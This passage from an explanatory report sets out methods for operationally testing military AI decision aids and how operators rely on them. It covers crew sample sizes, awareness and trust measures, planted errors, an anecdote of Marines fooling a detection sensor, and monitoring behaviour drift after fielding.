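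A programme manager may object that four cells, several capability levels and a dozen crews cost too much for testing software that only gives advice. Aircraft, ranges and trained crews are expensive, and testing takes crews away from their squadrons. The Department of Defense expects early tests to avoid costly rework, but it gives no figures with that claim to show whether the savings would cover the cost of testing.

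Most of the expensive flying is unnecessary. According to DOT&E, the Navy compared old and upgraded versions of a torpedo's guidance section by running both through identical scenarios in a simulation that included the real hardware, and validated the simulation with a limited number of trials in the water. The squadron can't copy this method completely because, unlike a torpedo, its aircraft have crews who can change their plans. But it can estimate the loss rates in a similar way, and use its crews mainly to find out which routes they choose.

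The smallest test worth running would put 12 ordinary crews in a simulator. Each crew plans and flies two missions without the detector. One crew from each matched pair, chosen at random, then gets the detector. All 12 crews plan and fly eight more missions, free to choose either route and, if they have the detector, whether to use it. This gives 120 simulated missions in total. Simulations and range trials provide the loss rates on each route, with and without the detector, and these rates go into the formula to give all four cells of the table. A few missions with imposed routes and a few live flights check whether real crews' results roughly match those rates.

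If outcomes within a crew correlate at ρ = 0.2, the eight later missions per crew give each group the equivalent of 20 independent missions, just above the 17 needed to detect a shift from 10% to 60%. The test would often miss a shift from 10% to 37%, and detecting one would take 11 crews in each group. The test also covers only one level of capability and would not show habits that take months to form.

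If the team can't run even 12 crews in a simulator, it can have crews plan missions on a map instead. That takes perhaps an hour per mission and still records the choice that matters most in this example. Crews may be bolder on paper than in the air, so a planning exercise is weaker evidence of how often they would fly over the forest. The team should not drop the group without the detector to save money. If it only knows that crews with the detector flew over the forest in 60% of their missions, it can't tell whether they would have done so anyway.

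## What to measure during a mission

A crew that keeps to its old route after getting a detector may still take off sooner, look out of the window less or stop asking the door observer questions. The table lists seven behaviours that a test team can record in most missions. Committing means doing something hard to reverse, such as entering the forest.

| Behaviour | Data source | Baseline comparison that would show a change |
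|---|---|---|
| Route and spacing | Position recorders on each helicopter | Share of flights over forest, and distance between helicopters, when crews without the system plan the same missions |
| Time to commit | Time stamps on the order, the plan and the first irreversible step | Minutes from the same information to the same step without the system |
| Options considered | Saved drafts, marked maps, recordings of the briefing | Number of different routes that crews without the system examine before choosing |
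| Advice opened and overridden | The system's log, matched with the crew's actions | How often crews without the system act as its hidden advice would have recommended |
| Independent checks | Eye tracker, cockpit video, requests to other sensors or units | Share of the same contacts that crews without the system check |
| Risk accepted | Position records combined with the launchers' true positions | Seconds within a launcher's range on the same missions without the system |
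| Messages between crew members | Intercom and radio recordings | Reports, questions and challenges per contact without the system, with the same seats filled |

Crews without the system receive no advice, so there is no obvious baseline for how crews respond to it. Testers can create one by running the detector in the baseline helicopters so that it logs alarms without sounding them. For example, crews who hear the alarms might turn away after 70% of them, while crews who don't hear them turn away after 45% of the logged alarms, perhaps because they have seen the launcher themselves. The alarms would then account for only about 25 of those 70 percentage points.

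Counts also need the right denominator. A crew that used to meet 10 contacts an hour and check 6 of them may meet 20 over the forest and check 8. Its checks per hour go up, but the share of contacts it checks drops from 60% to 40%.

The options a crew considered are the hardest thing to record, because people do much of the weighing in their heads. The airline pilots in Layton's study thought aloud, which would also work in a planning room but would block the intercom in a cockpit.

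Messages can show both what a crew knows and how its members work together. *Scientific Measurement of Situation Awareness in Operational Testing* (Green, Armstrong and Mantua, 2023) suggests using the reports that units already send to answer a commander's most important questions about the enemy and the terrain. Testers would work out what share of the known facts a crew reported, how many reports were right and how long they took. This doesn't interrupt anyone, but Green and her colleagues stress that the idea is still untested.

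### Different strategies behind similar scores

*Model Cards for AI Teammates* (Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment that shows what a mission score can miss. The 60 participants were recruited at a university, and nearly all were experienced video-game players. Each flew one simulated surveillance aircraft while an AI flew another. In four-minute rounds, they had to find out which targets were hostile, then fly closer to identify the hostile targets' weapons, which could damage the aircraft. The AI's aircraft could withstand more damage than the participant's. Participants could let the AI choose its own priorities, set its priorities themselves or steer its aircraft directly. The AI did more than give advice, but the same kinds of measures would suit a decision-support system.

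Twenty participants first read a six-page description of the AI, 20 flew a practice round with it, and 20 learned only how to give it commands. The three groups' average scores over four rounds were practically the same (1,287, 1,295 and 1,275).

The software also recorded how participants controlled the AI, who identified the weapons, and how long the two aircraft spent in the same quarter of the map. Participants who had read the description or practised were more likely to send the AI to identify weapons, which left the dangerous work to the sturdier aircraft. Those who had read the description also steered the AI directly more often than the others did, and let it choose its own priorities less often. The differences between groups were clearest in the first two rounds and then narrowed.

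The scoring helps explain how bold and cautious players could earn similar totals. Losing four health points lowered the score by 280 points, while finishing 19 seconds early with everything identified raised it by 285. Participants who left all the risk to the AI typically scored about 1,300.

Bowers and colleagues think the written description made people stick to this safe plan, which kept many of them from scoring higher. Scores varied less in that group (a standard deviation of 140, compared with 236 and 253 in the other groups), but the difference was not statistically significant. The explanation is plausible but still needs a direct test.

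In interviews, six participants who had not practised with the AI said they had hesitated to let it choose its own priorities because they did not understand how it chose them and would not experiment while points were at stake. The log could not show this reason, so a tester with only the log might have concluded that they had tried this mode and found it poor.

### What operators know, feel and trust

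Behaviour is also a poor guide to situation awareness. A pilot may avoid a launcher by luck, or see it and still choose badly. Testers can question the pilot or attach sensors, and the usual methods differ in how much they disrupt the mission.

| Instrument | What the operator does | Score | Disturbance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) | Answers factual questions while the simulation is frozen and the screens are blank | Share of correct answers | Stops the mission |
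| Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM) | Accepts a waiting question when there is time, and answers with the screens still on | Time taken to answer correctly | Adds a task while the mission continues |
| Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) | Rates own understanding, the demand on attention and the supply of it | Understanding − (demand − supply) | None until afterwards |
| NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX) | Rates six aspects of workload | Plain or weighted average | None until afterwards |
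| Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST) | Rates agreement with nine statements about the system | Averages for understanding and performance | None until afterwards |
| Eye tracker | Looks at the displays and surroundings as usual | Place, number and length of looks | Set-up beforehand; headgear may get in the way |
| Heart and brain sensors | Wears the sensors | Changes in heart or brain activity | Fitting, and sometimes less freedom to move |

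SAGAT and SPAM results depend on the quality of the questions, which testers usually write after interviewing experienced operators about their goals, the decisions they face and the information each decision needs. A helicopter pilot might have to say where the nearest reported launcher is (perceiving), whether it can reach the aircraft on its present heading (understanding), and whether a detour would still leave time to reach the wounded soldier (projecting).

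Bowers's team froze each four-minute round three times and asked each participant 48 questions in all. The three groups scored similarly. But the questions the team describes were about the aircraft's positions and health, so they mainly tested perception. The groups could still have differed in how well they predicted what would happen next.

*Measuring Situation Awareness* (2026), a review of 14 earlier systematic reviews, found the most extensive evidence of validity for SAGAT and recommends it as current best practice, despite concerns about its practicality. According to Green and colleagues, SAGAT and SPAM predict performance about equally well, but how well they do so is disputed. In *Statistical Significance Filtering Overestimates Effects and Impedes Falsification* (2020), Bakdash, Marusich and colleagues criticised a synthesis by Mica Endsley, who created SAGAT, for selecting published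 results by statistical significance, which exaggerates effects. A later meta-analysis of 87 studies, *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), found a moderate link between awareness and task performance.

SART is far easier to use, but its score mixes workload with awareness. Suppose a pilot rates understanding at 5, demand at 6 and supply at 4, for a score of 3. If a detector lowers his demand rating to 3, the score rises to 6 even though he understands no more than before. SART also predicts performance only weakly. A pilot who has missed a second launcher can't lower his rating to account for it, because he doesn't know it is there. SART measures how aware people think they are, which is still worth knowing when a factual test shows that they are wrong.

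Testers cannot freeze a real helicopter in flight, so Green and colleagues propose short separate sessions in a simulator, or excursions of less than a day within the operational test. Separate sessions also keep the questions from spoiling any measure of how often crews look out unprompted, since a pilot asked about launchers every few minutes will start looking for them.

Workload needs its own measure. The NASA-TLX, published by Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland in 1988, asks people to rate mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, their own performance, effort and frustration. In the original version, people also compare these factors in pairs and choose which mattered more, and their choices determine the weights in the average. Researchers have used it for decades, and ratings generally go up when tasks get harder. But a rating at the end of a flight covers the whole flight, so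 it can hide a short period of high workload. If workload was 20 out of 100 for 50 minutes and 95 for the ten minutes over the forest, the average is 32.5.

Workload and awareness can also diverge. In *Divergence in situation awareness and workload* (Endsley, Dixon and colleagues, 2024), operators of unmanned vehicles lost about 20% of their situation awareness as workload increased. In Bowers's experiment, participants who had practised with the AI reported more effort and frustration than the others, but their awareness and scores were about the same.

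TOAST has four statements about whether the operator understands the system and five about how well the system performs. *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems* (Porter and Fealing, 2022) recommends it for any user of any system, including for predicting misuse and disuse. Validation studies with military-affiliated and civilian samples supported the two-part division and found that TOAST scores were related to scores on similar concepts. These results are good evidence that TOAST measures trust, but weaker evidence that it predicts which operators will turn in response to an alarm, given the gap between trust and use among the Army aviators Ranes studied.

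Testers should keep the two averages separate, because a pilot who rates the detector's performance high but his own understanding of it low may be relying on it without knowing where it fails. They should also keep the survey's original wording. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025), which examined an older trust scale, warns that changing a validated survey can easily undo its validation.

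### Where the commander was looking

An eye tracker estimates where someone is looking and records fixations, the short pauses of the gaze on one spot. It can show whether a pilot looked out of the window before turning, without anyone having to ask him, but not whether he noticed what he was looking at. Pupil size is harder to interpret because pupils widen both with mental effort and in dim light. A pilot's pupils could widen because he is making a difficult decision or because the helicopter has flown into the shadow of a hill.

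A systematic review, *Physiological measurements of situation awareness*, compared body signals with direct tests such as SAGAT. Green and colleagues interpret the review as showing that eye and heart measures can help assess awareness, but that the research does not yet support firm recommendations. Festa, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Physiological measurement of situation awareness*, tested two brain measures that don't require pausing the task. They recorded electrical activity in 29 people and changes in the brain's blood oxygen in 24. Such equipment is expensive and produces medical data that experts must interpret and the test team must protect.

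An eye tracker can also be part of the decision aid. Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026), in *Eyes on the Mission*, tested such an aid with 25 students, most of them in military training programmes. Each student acted as a mission commander who directed three simulated drone operators and protected a convoy in hostile territory. If the commander didn't look at an important change, such as the loss of a drone, within three seconds, the tool displayed a message, changed a colour or made a red box blink. Every commander did one mission with this help and one without, in varying order.

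The mission score ran from 0 to 100. The convoy's remaining health counted for 50%, completion time for 35% and reporting late air strikes for 15%. On average, commanders scored higher with the tool (p = 0.013), but the gain appeared only among those who did the mission without it first (p < 0.001). Those who started with the tool scored about the same on both missions (p = 0.77).

Jei and colleagues consider it possible that the tool helps only people who already know the task. A simpler explanation, that the tool helps everyone by the same amount and practice also raises scores, fits the results just as well. Suppose the tool and practice each add five points. Commanders who start without the tool gain both on their second mission and improve by ten points. Commanders who start with the tool lose its five points on their second mission but gain five from practice, so their two scores are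 equal. The researchers call for a comparison between separate groups, which would remove the effect of practice.

The other data make the result harder to explain. In interviews, 88% of the commanders said they had not noticed the cues, and the three quoted in the article all said the messages had helped them. Commanders did not look at the message area significantly more often with the tool. Their median number of fixations there was lower, at 25 compared with 32.5 without it. They also spent less time looking at the convoy's health bar, a median total of 13 seconds with the tool and 19 without it. The tool may have freed their attention, or, as the researchers suggest, the convoy may have been in less trouble, so commanders had less reason to check.

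The tool did not clearly speed up decisions either. After an interruption, commanders took a median of seven seconds to make a complex decision with the tool and 11 seconds without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. For simple decisions, the medians were five seconds with the tool and four without it. The researchers could not calibrate the eye tracker for two commanders and had to discard their missions with the tool. A test team should expect to lose more data in a vibrating helicopter than in a laboratory.

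### Following one false alarm

To learn why a commander did better or a pilot turned, testers have to link the different kinds of data for the same person and event. Averages can mislead because a squadron's average trust in its detector might rise in the same month that its number of checks falls, even if the pilots whose trust rose aren't the ones who stopped checking.

Suppose that at 14:32:10 in a simulated mission, the detector reports a launcher ahead on the left, but the signal comes from a weather radar. According to the log, the pilot begins turning right four seconds later. The eye-tracking data show that he looked at the detector's display and not out of the left window, and the intercom recording is silent until the turn has begun. The detour adds five minutes to the mission. These records suggest automation bias, but the pilot may have had no other evidence.

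The survey and test data narrow down the possible explanations. Before the flight, the pilot's TOAST ratings of the detector averaged 6.2 out of 7 on the statements about performance and 3.0 on those about understanding. Three minutes before the alarm, he correctly named the weather radar in answer to a SPAM question about which known radar stations were nearby. He therefore had evidence that could have made him doubt the alarm, although the question may have reminded him of it. His moderate NASA-TLX rating covers the whole hour, so it doesn't show his workload during those four seconds.

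In the interview, a tester replays the recording up to the alarm and, before revealing that the alarm was false, asks what the pilot knew and expected. The pilot answers that he remembered the weather radar but assumed the detector could tell it from a launcher. He gave the alarm too much weight because he was wrong about what the detector could do. Adding a line about weather radars to the briefing would probably help him more than reminding him to look out of the window.

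The diagnosis would have been different if the pilot had said that he suspected a false alarm but thought it was worth losing five minutes to avoid a possible missile. The same turn would then have been a sound decision, and he would need no retraining. If he had said that he checked the left window first, the eye-tracking record would have shown that he was wrong, just as Mosier's pilots were wrong about the cues they remembered.

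All these measurements depend on every log, recording and questionnaire using the same clock and identifying each pilot by the same code. If the eye tracker's clock is five seconds slow, a look out of the window just after a turn will appear to have come before it. Codes are better than names because pilots who fear for their careers will be less frank about what they failed to check.

A team can't interview crews about every alarm, so it should decide beforehand which events to follow up. It should include a random sample of correct alarms along with the false ones, and use the same replay and questions for both. The correct alarms would show whether a pilot who turned without looking out on a false alarm also does so when the launcher is real. If he does, not looking is his normal habit and doesn't explain why this false alarm fooled him.

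## Testing with wrong advice, lost systems and adapting opponents

Testers learned why the pilot turned away from a weather radar only because the detector made its error while they were recording. If a decision-support system works well throughout a test, crews that check its advice will get nearly the same results as crews that have stopped checking.

Suppose six crews fly eight missions each, with one launcher per mission, and the detector marks 90% of launchers. It will miss about five of the 48. Crews that keep searching for launchers themselves might spot three or four of those five, and crews that have stopped searching would spot none. A difference of three or four launchers in 48 could easily be due to chance.

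Helmer, Boardman and colleagues (2024), in *Human-centred Test and Evaluation of Military AI*, write that many military capabilities assume a person will fix the machine's errors, but that testers don't effectively check this assumption. They also point out that the more accurate system can be the worse choice. If a system is right 95% of the time and its operators catch 20% of its errors, together they are right 96% of the time. A system that is right 90% of the time reaches 97% if its operators catch 70% of its errors.

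Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) likewise warn in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* that an operator's presence does not guarantee human oversight. They reviewed 240 testing practices for AI that pursues goals with little supervision, but left assessing the supervision itself to later work because that requires experiments with people.

Testers can give crews wrong advice, take the system away during a mission, or let an opponent look for the system's weaknesses.

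### Choosing what goes wrong

Error injection means deliberately giving crews wrong advice or withholding advice they would normally get. The errors should be ones the system could really make. If a pilot ignores an alarm for a launcher in the middle of a lake, that shows little about whether the pilot would catch a realistic error. The best source of realistic errors is the record of mistakes the system made in developmental tests.

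If that record is short, testers can use the six questions in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025), which were written to help designers consider how an AI system can fail. The table applies them to the squadron's detector.

| Question about the system | Error to plant |
|---|---|
| Accuracy: how often is its output acceptable? | No alarm for an ordinary launcher |
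| Bias: do its errors follow a pattern? | An alarm for every weather radar of one type |
| Variability: does the same input give the same output? | An alarm on the way out but none on the way back |
| Stability: does a small change in input change the output a lot? | A direction that jumps when the helicopter turns slightly |
| Uncertainty: does it report how confident it is? | A faint signal shown as a certain launcher |
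| Robustness: does it cope at the edge of its intended conditions? | Late alarms over dense trees |

For a planning tool, an equivalent would be a target based on an outdated database entry, like the one for the school in Minab.

Errors should also vary in severity. *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* grades failures in automated driving by how soon the car would leave the road if the driver did nothing. Testers could grade missed launchers by how many seconds pass between a launcher becoming visible and the helicopter coming within its range. A pilot who glances outside now and then will probably see the launcher if that gap is 60 seconds, but if it is ten, only a crew that is always looking will. There is also a risk, according to the driving study, that people who repeatedly meet the same few types of failure become practised at handling them.

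The rate of errors matters because people watch a poor system more closely. Harvard D3, a research institute, describes an experiment in which recruiters with visibly imperfect AI spent more time on each application and checked the AI's claims, while those with better AI worked faster and delegated more. If testers made the detector miss half of all launchers, crews would be more watchful in the test than they will be in the squadron.

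In a simulator, testers can control when errors occur without increasing their number. They know where every launcher is, so they can correct the detector's natural misses and insert the same number of misses at times they choose. They have less reason to plant false alarms, since the detector already produced about five on the flight to the wounded soldier.

### Hiding the errors and keeping crews safe

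Testers should load the errors before the mission, so that nobody has to change the system in flight and no flicker on the display reveals them. The staff who brief and observe the crew shouldn't know which missions contain errors, because their tone may change when one is due. Testers should tell crews in advance that the test may include faults, but not what kind or when, and crews should agree to take part on those terms. Crews should also get the same information about the detector's reliability that squadrons will get in service.

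The launchers in a live test are radio transmitters that can't fire, so the danger comes from how the crew reacts. A pilot who sees a launcher late may turn hard at low height over trees. Testers should therefore save the severe errors for the simulator. For live flights, they can set a minimum height and put someone on the ground who knows when the errors are scheduled and can immediately radio the correct information to the crew. They should never alter equipment that keeps the aircraft away from terrain or other aircraft, or plant errors in an identification aid while soldiers carry live ammunition.

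After interviewing a crew, the testers should tell its members which errors were planted, because pilots may otherwise return to their squadron with a false idea of how well the detector works. But a debriefed crew may tell the next crew about the errors. The testers can avoid this by holding all the debriefings on the last day, provided no crew flies real missions with the detector before then. If crews do fly such missions, the testers should, for safety, debrief each crew before its next real flight and use different errors for later crews.

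### The first failure

According to slides from a NASA lecture, people respond particularly badly the first time automation fails, because they don't expect it at all. A crew that has seen one failure may catch the second because it is now looking for one, so each crew's first response can be tested only once.

In a 2015 experiment by Wickens and colleagues, participants used an aid to diagnose faults in a simulated process control task. The aid worked perfectly for several trials, then gave one group wrong advice and another group none. Losing the advice made participants slower and somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

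In the smallest test of the squadron's detector, only six crews have the detector, so there are only six first responses. Even if all six crews catch their first error, the result is weak evidence that other crews would. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of catching all of n independent errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The highest miss rate that still gives a perfect record at least a 5% chance is

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

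| Errors planted, all caught | Miss rate could still be up to |
|---|---|
| 6 | 39% |
| 12 | 22% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Crews that miss one in seven of a detector's errors (14%) would still catch all 20 planted errors in about one test in 20, so a perfect record in a test of that size doesn't show that crews reliably catch the detector's mistakes. The 14% is the 95% upper confidence bound on the miss rate, and it assumes that responses to the errors are independent. If five crews met four errors each, only five responses were to a crew's first error, and the upper bound on the miss rate for those is 45%.

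Helmer and colleagues write that testers of most systems can get tens of participants at best, so many programmes could not collect 59 first responses. A small test is better at exposing a serious problem than at ruling one out. If four of the six crews miss their first error, the true miss rate is probably at least 27%. That is enough reason to change the display or the training before buying more detectors.

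### Whether planted errors make crews suspicious

One objection to error injection is that it changes the behaviour it is meant to measure. A crew that has noticed one mistake by the detector may check everything for the rest of the test, which squadrons in service would not do.

People do become more watchful, but the effect has limits. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* cites research in which people detected more failures when an aid was less reliable, but still fewer than people doing the task by hand. Skitka's students had heard that their aid could be wrong and still followed most of its wrong directives. In an older experiment that MITRE (2021) describes, students could choose whether to let automation sort characters into letters and numbers, and no fewer of them used it after it failed. In a follow-up with pilots, a third kept using the automation the whole time it was failing.

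Suspicion may also wear off. *How Can I Trust You?*, a study of automated driving, starts from the hypothesis that drivers monitor the automation more as soon as it fails, then gradually less as it works again. If that is right, a few days of faultless flights between planted errors would bring crews closer to their usual habits.

If crews miss the planted errors even though they are still suspicious, ordinary crews would probably miss at least as many, so the bad result stands. A good result is less reliable because ordinary crews might miss errors that suspicious crews catch. Suspicion can also make crews reject good advice or avoid the forest, which would distort the comparison of routes, so the eight missions that measure route choice should come before those with planted errors. To see how suspicious crews have become, testers can give some crews no planted errors and compare how often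 each group checks its contacts.

### Nurses with good and bad predictions

A larger experiment measured how people perform with advice ranging from very good to very bad. Dane Morey, Michael Rayo and David Woods, the critic of the substitution myth, published it in *npj Digital Medicine* in June 2025. According to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each assessed ten patient cases, rating their concern for each patient from 0 to 10. Participants performed well if they gave high ratings to patients heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

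All participants saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they also saw an AI prediction of how likely an emergency was, AI annotations marking relevant data, both, or neither. The cases came from past intensive care patients, and the algorithm's predictions ranged from accurate to badly misleading.

*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025) reports that participants were 53% to 67% better at telling emergencies from other cases with the most accurate AI predictions than without AI, and 96% to 120% worse with the most misleading ones. Suppose that without AI, participants rate their concern an average of three points higher for emergencies than for other cases. A 60% improvement widens that gap to 4.8 points. A 100% decline closes it, and a 120% decline reverses it, so that participants are more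 concerned about the patients who are not in danger.

The algorithm did poorly on some cases that participants found easy on their own, so the two could have corrected each other. But participants got those easy cases wrong when the prediction was misleading. Adding annotations to the prediction made no significant difference, even when the annotated data did not support the prediction. Rayo thinks the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed everything else on the screen.

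Morey and his colleagues therefore want evaluators to test people and AI together and to report results separately for cases in which the AI does well, struggles and fails, because an average can hide the failures. If the AI improved performance by 60% in nine cases out of ten and worsened it by 110% in the tenth, the average would still be a 43% gain, but the patient in the tenth case might die. They also warn against relying only on patching the faults a test finds, because every test misses some and a patch can add new ones. They would rather help people recognise and recover from failures nobody has foreseen.

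This is good evidence that the same tool can help and harm the same kind of user, but only 12 participants were licensed nurses, and all participants judged records on a screen, without a patient to examine or a colleague to ask. The experiment also does not show how often a hospital would encounter such misleading predictions. To estimate its losses, a squadron would need to know both how crews perform at each level of advice and how often each level occurs.

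The researchers call their method joint activity testing. Morey and Rayo's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)* describes measuring how people and machines perform together as the challenge increases, to anticipate situations that nobody tested. For the squadron, testers could plot the share of launchers that crews avoid against how late the detector's alarms come. If the share falls gently from 95% to 85% as the delay grows, crews are making up for the detector. A sudden drop to 40% would show that they depend on it. Any prediction for delays longer than those tested would still be a guess.

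There are few outside assessments of the method. *Designing for Work with Intelligent Entities* (2024), a review published before the nurse study, calls the group's work "not yet definitive" but promising. Morey and Rayo have used the method in healthcare and in intelligence analysis, which is the closest published use to a military one. Ohio State University's *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, a page for potential licensees, lists defence among the possible applications, but this is not evidence that any armed force has adopted the method. The researchers say it is slower and more expensive than automated tests of an algorithm and takes considerable expertise. Most of their earlier projects had 20 to 30 participants, about the number a military test team might manage.

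### Taking the system away

Withdrawing the detector tests whether a crew can finish a mission without it. The timing matters, since a crew over the forest may have flown there only because it had the detector, while a crew over open country would have been there anyway. In at least some missions, testers should withdraw the detector over the forest and record whether the crew turns back, flies on or had already planned a way out.

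Testers also need to compare these crews with crews that never had the detector. Suppose crews find 90% of launchers with the detector working and 55% after losing it. Part of that 35-point drop is the detector's own contribution, which no crew could be expected to replace. If crews that never had the detector find 70% by eye over the same forest, 15 of the 35 points come from the other crews' dependence on it. Testers will have to assign some crews to search without the detector, because few would choose to.

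A system can fail visibly or silently. If the screen goes dark, the crew knows at once that it has to keep watch itself. If the detector stops receiving signals but still shows an empty map, the crew may assume that nothing is there.

Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation*, studied silent failures with 204 students in a simulated air traffic control task. Half had software that highlighted conflicts, meaning aircraft that might come too close to each other, and half had software that moved the aircraft apart by itself. Each version missed six of 30 conflicts while the display still showed it as active. Students with the highlighting version fixed the missed conflicts faster. Students fixed fewer missed conflicts when their workload or fatigue was above their own usual level. A test team that makes the software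 fail only when crews are rested and have little to do may therefore overestimate how well crews cope.

The automation in this study failed to act on single conflicts but otherwise kept working, so the results may not apply when operators lose the whole system.

### Opponents who learn

Testers plant errors that they have imagined or that the system has made before, but an enemy will look for new ones. In its Squad X programme, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA learned how quickly people can find them. DARPA's *With Squad X, Dismounted Units Partner with AI to Dominate Battlespace* (2019) describes the programme's aim as letting infantry squads work with AI and autonomous systems to make better decisions in combat.

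Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* retells one trial from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds*. Marines spent six days walking in front of a sensor so that its software could learn to detect people. On the seventh day, they tried to touch the sensor without being detected. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, and one walked holding a stripped fir tree in front of him. All eight Marines reached the sensor undetected.

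The story comes second-hand from a DARPA official through Scharre, who stressed in 2023 that it no longer showed what AI could do. Detection software has improved a great deal since. But people will also invent new tricks, and nobody knows in advance whether an updated detector will recognise them.

No crew in the story was relying on the sensor. The official remembered that "you could hear them giggling the whole time", so a nearby sentry would probably have caught the pair in the box. But a squad equipped with the sensor might not have posted one. DARPA (2018) reported that Squad X systems let a squad complete a mission that would normally take a platoon, which is several times larger. A squad covering a platoon's ground has few people to spare for guard duty, and a sensor that watches for intruders gives it an obvious reason to post fewer sentries.

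The invented figures below show how this could go wrong. Sentries miss 30% of intruders, however they approach. The sensor misses 10% of intruders who walk and all who come in disguise. Its misses are unrelated to the sentries' misses.

| Who is watching | Intruders who get through by walking | Intruders who get through in disguise |
|---|---|---|
| Sentries only | 30% | 30% |
| Sensor and sentries | 3% | 30% |
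| Sensor only | 10% | 100% |

The sensor alone does better than the sentries alone against intruders who walk, so a squad leader who needs people elsewhere could reasonably send the sentries away. But once the enemy learns to use disguises, the squad would have been safer with its sentries and no sensor. Testers who kept the sentries in place would miss this harm, because they would find that the sensor never made things worse.

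To study this, testers need an opposing force that is free to experiment and squads that decide for themselves how many sentries to post. Some squads should face the same opponents without a sensor, because opponents get better at sneaking in general and the team might otherwise blame the sensor for that improvement. The opponents should know only what a real enemy could find out, perhaps by watching from a distance at first and examining a captured sensor later. The Marines had six days in front of their sensor, which an enemy might not get.

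Opponents can also learn from what crews do. If the squadron starts flying over the forest, the enemy may move launchers there from open country. Suppose this raises the loss rate over the forest from 9% to 13% and lowers it over open country from 2% to 1%. With 60% of flights over the forest, the overall loss rate would rise from 6.2% to 8.2% without any further change to the detector or the crews' plans. Testers who put launchers in fixed positions would miss this increase, so the opposing force should be free to move its launchers between missions.

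## Monitoring behaviour after fielding

An operational test lasts a few weeks and shows how crews used the detector during that time. The results can go out of date even if nobody changes the software.

After 50 flights, pilots may recognise the alarms that usually come from weather radars and check the others less carefully. Units also rewrite their procedures. A squadron may drop the rule that the co-pilot must confirm every alarm, because confirming adds seconds and the detector has usually been right. People find new uses for a system too. Headquarters might start using the detector's recordings to choose roads for convoys, although testers studied only how helicopter crews used it.

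*The Belief Update Gate* (2026), a study of how people revise their expectations of AI, notes that a user who has seen a system perform well may expect it to do as well in a later, quite different task. A pilot who moves to headquarters could trust the detector's recordings for convoys because the detector worked well for him in the air.

Testers can't look up how fast such habits change. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), an analysis of how reliance is measured, found that researchers mostly study one-off interactions and have paid less attention to how reliance changes over time.

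### Data drift, model drift and behaviour drift

Behaviour drift is a gradual change in how operators use a system after it is fielded. In *Boosting Metacognition in Entangled Human–AI Interaction to Navigate Cognitive–Behavioral Drift*, Lopez-Lopez, Abels and colleagues (2026) describe drift that includes changes in what people delegate to AI and how often they verify its output. Their paper proposes a framework for research on chatbots and reports no new measurements, but they argue that users are probably unaware of their own drift. If so, asking pilots whether they check less than they used to won't reveal much. They also expect one user's lower standards to spread to others, as could happen when pilots swap stories.

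Two other kinds of drift can look similar from outside.

| Kind | What changes | Example | How to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data drift | The signals the system receives | The enemy brings in a new radar | Compare recent recordings with those from the test |
| Model drift | The system's output for the same signals | The developer installs an update | Replay old recordings through the current version |
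| Behaviour drift | What crews do with the same advice | Pilots stop looking out before they turn | Repeat a simulator mission from the test, with the same advice |

Engineers also sometimes use "model drift" to mean that a fixed model has become less accurate because its data have changed. The table lists this as data drift because the model still gives the same output for the same signal.

Behaviour drift can cause data drift. When the squadron moves its flights to the forest, the detector receives weaker signals, even if the enemy has changed nothing. An engineer who saw only the recordings might think the enemy had changed its behaviour. Sorting the recordings by terrain would show that signals over the forest have not changed, but that there are more of them.

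### What to log and who sees it

For each piece of advice, the log should record the time, the software version, what the crew did and whether anyone checked the advice first. It should also record launchers that crews or intelligence staff found without an alarm, because otherwise nobody can study how crews behave when the system gives no alarm.

For a sample of plans, planning staff could also record their own first choice before seeing the tool's, as *Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis* (2026) recommends for doctors. The log would then show how often the tool corrects or misleads them.

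When an operator rejects a system's advice, the reason should be recorded. Richard and colleagues point out that approval rates rise both when a system gets better and when approval becomes routine, so they want testers to measure rejections and the reasons for them. *A testable framework linking diagnostic AI contribution to outcome measurement* (2026) suggests breaking down override rates by specialty, ward and seniority. A senior specialist who overrides most alerts may need different help from a junior doctor who accepts most of them.

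Crews should see their own records after each flight, and squadron trainers should see totals. A test team outside the chain of command needs the full log and the authority to ask for a new test. The developer needs to know about the system's errors but not which pilot was flying.

### Phased release and missions without the system

Headquarters can equip one squadron every three months, in random order, so that there are squadrons without the detector to compare with. Suppose the first squadron's forest share rises from 10% to 40%, while squadrons still waiting for the detector go from 10% to 20% because headquarters has ordered more pick-ups. The detector then accounts for about 20 points of the first squadron's 30-point rise. With so few squadrons this is a rough estimate, but it is better than attributing the whole rise to the detector.

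Once every squadron has the detector, the only remaining baseline is missions flown without it. A few randomly chosen crews can fly these in a simulator every few months, since switching off a working detector in combat would put lives at risk. The results mean little without a measurement from before the detector arrived, as the colonoscopy studies showed.

The plan should also state in advance what will lead to a new test.

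| Trigger | Smallest useful test |
|---|---|
| New software version | Replay old recordings and look for new errors; fly with crews if there are any that matter |
| New kind of mission or terrain | Missions there, with crews free to plan |
| Smaller crew or looser procedure | Withdrawal of the detector in mid-mission, with the new crew |
| Change in behaviour that nobody can explain | Planted errors in a simulator |
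| Two years since the last test | A repeat of the original comparison with current crews |

The two years are a guess and should be shorter for a squadron with many new pilots. Under the clinical framework, if alerts keep increasing but the number clinicians act on doesn't rise in proportion, the hospital should redesign the work, re-tune the system or consider withdrawing it.

### A chart for slow changes

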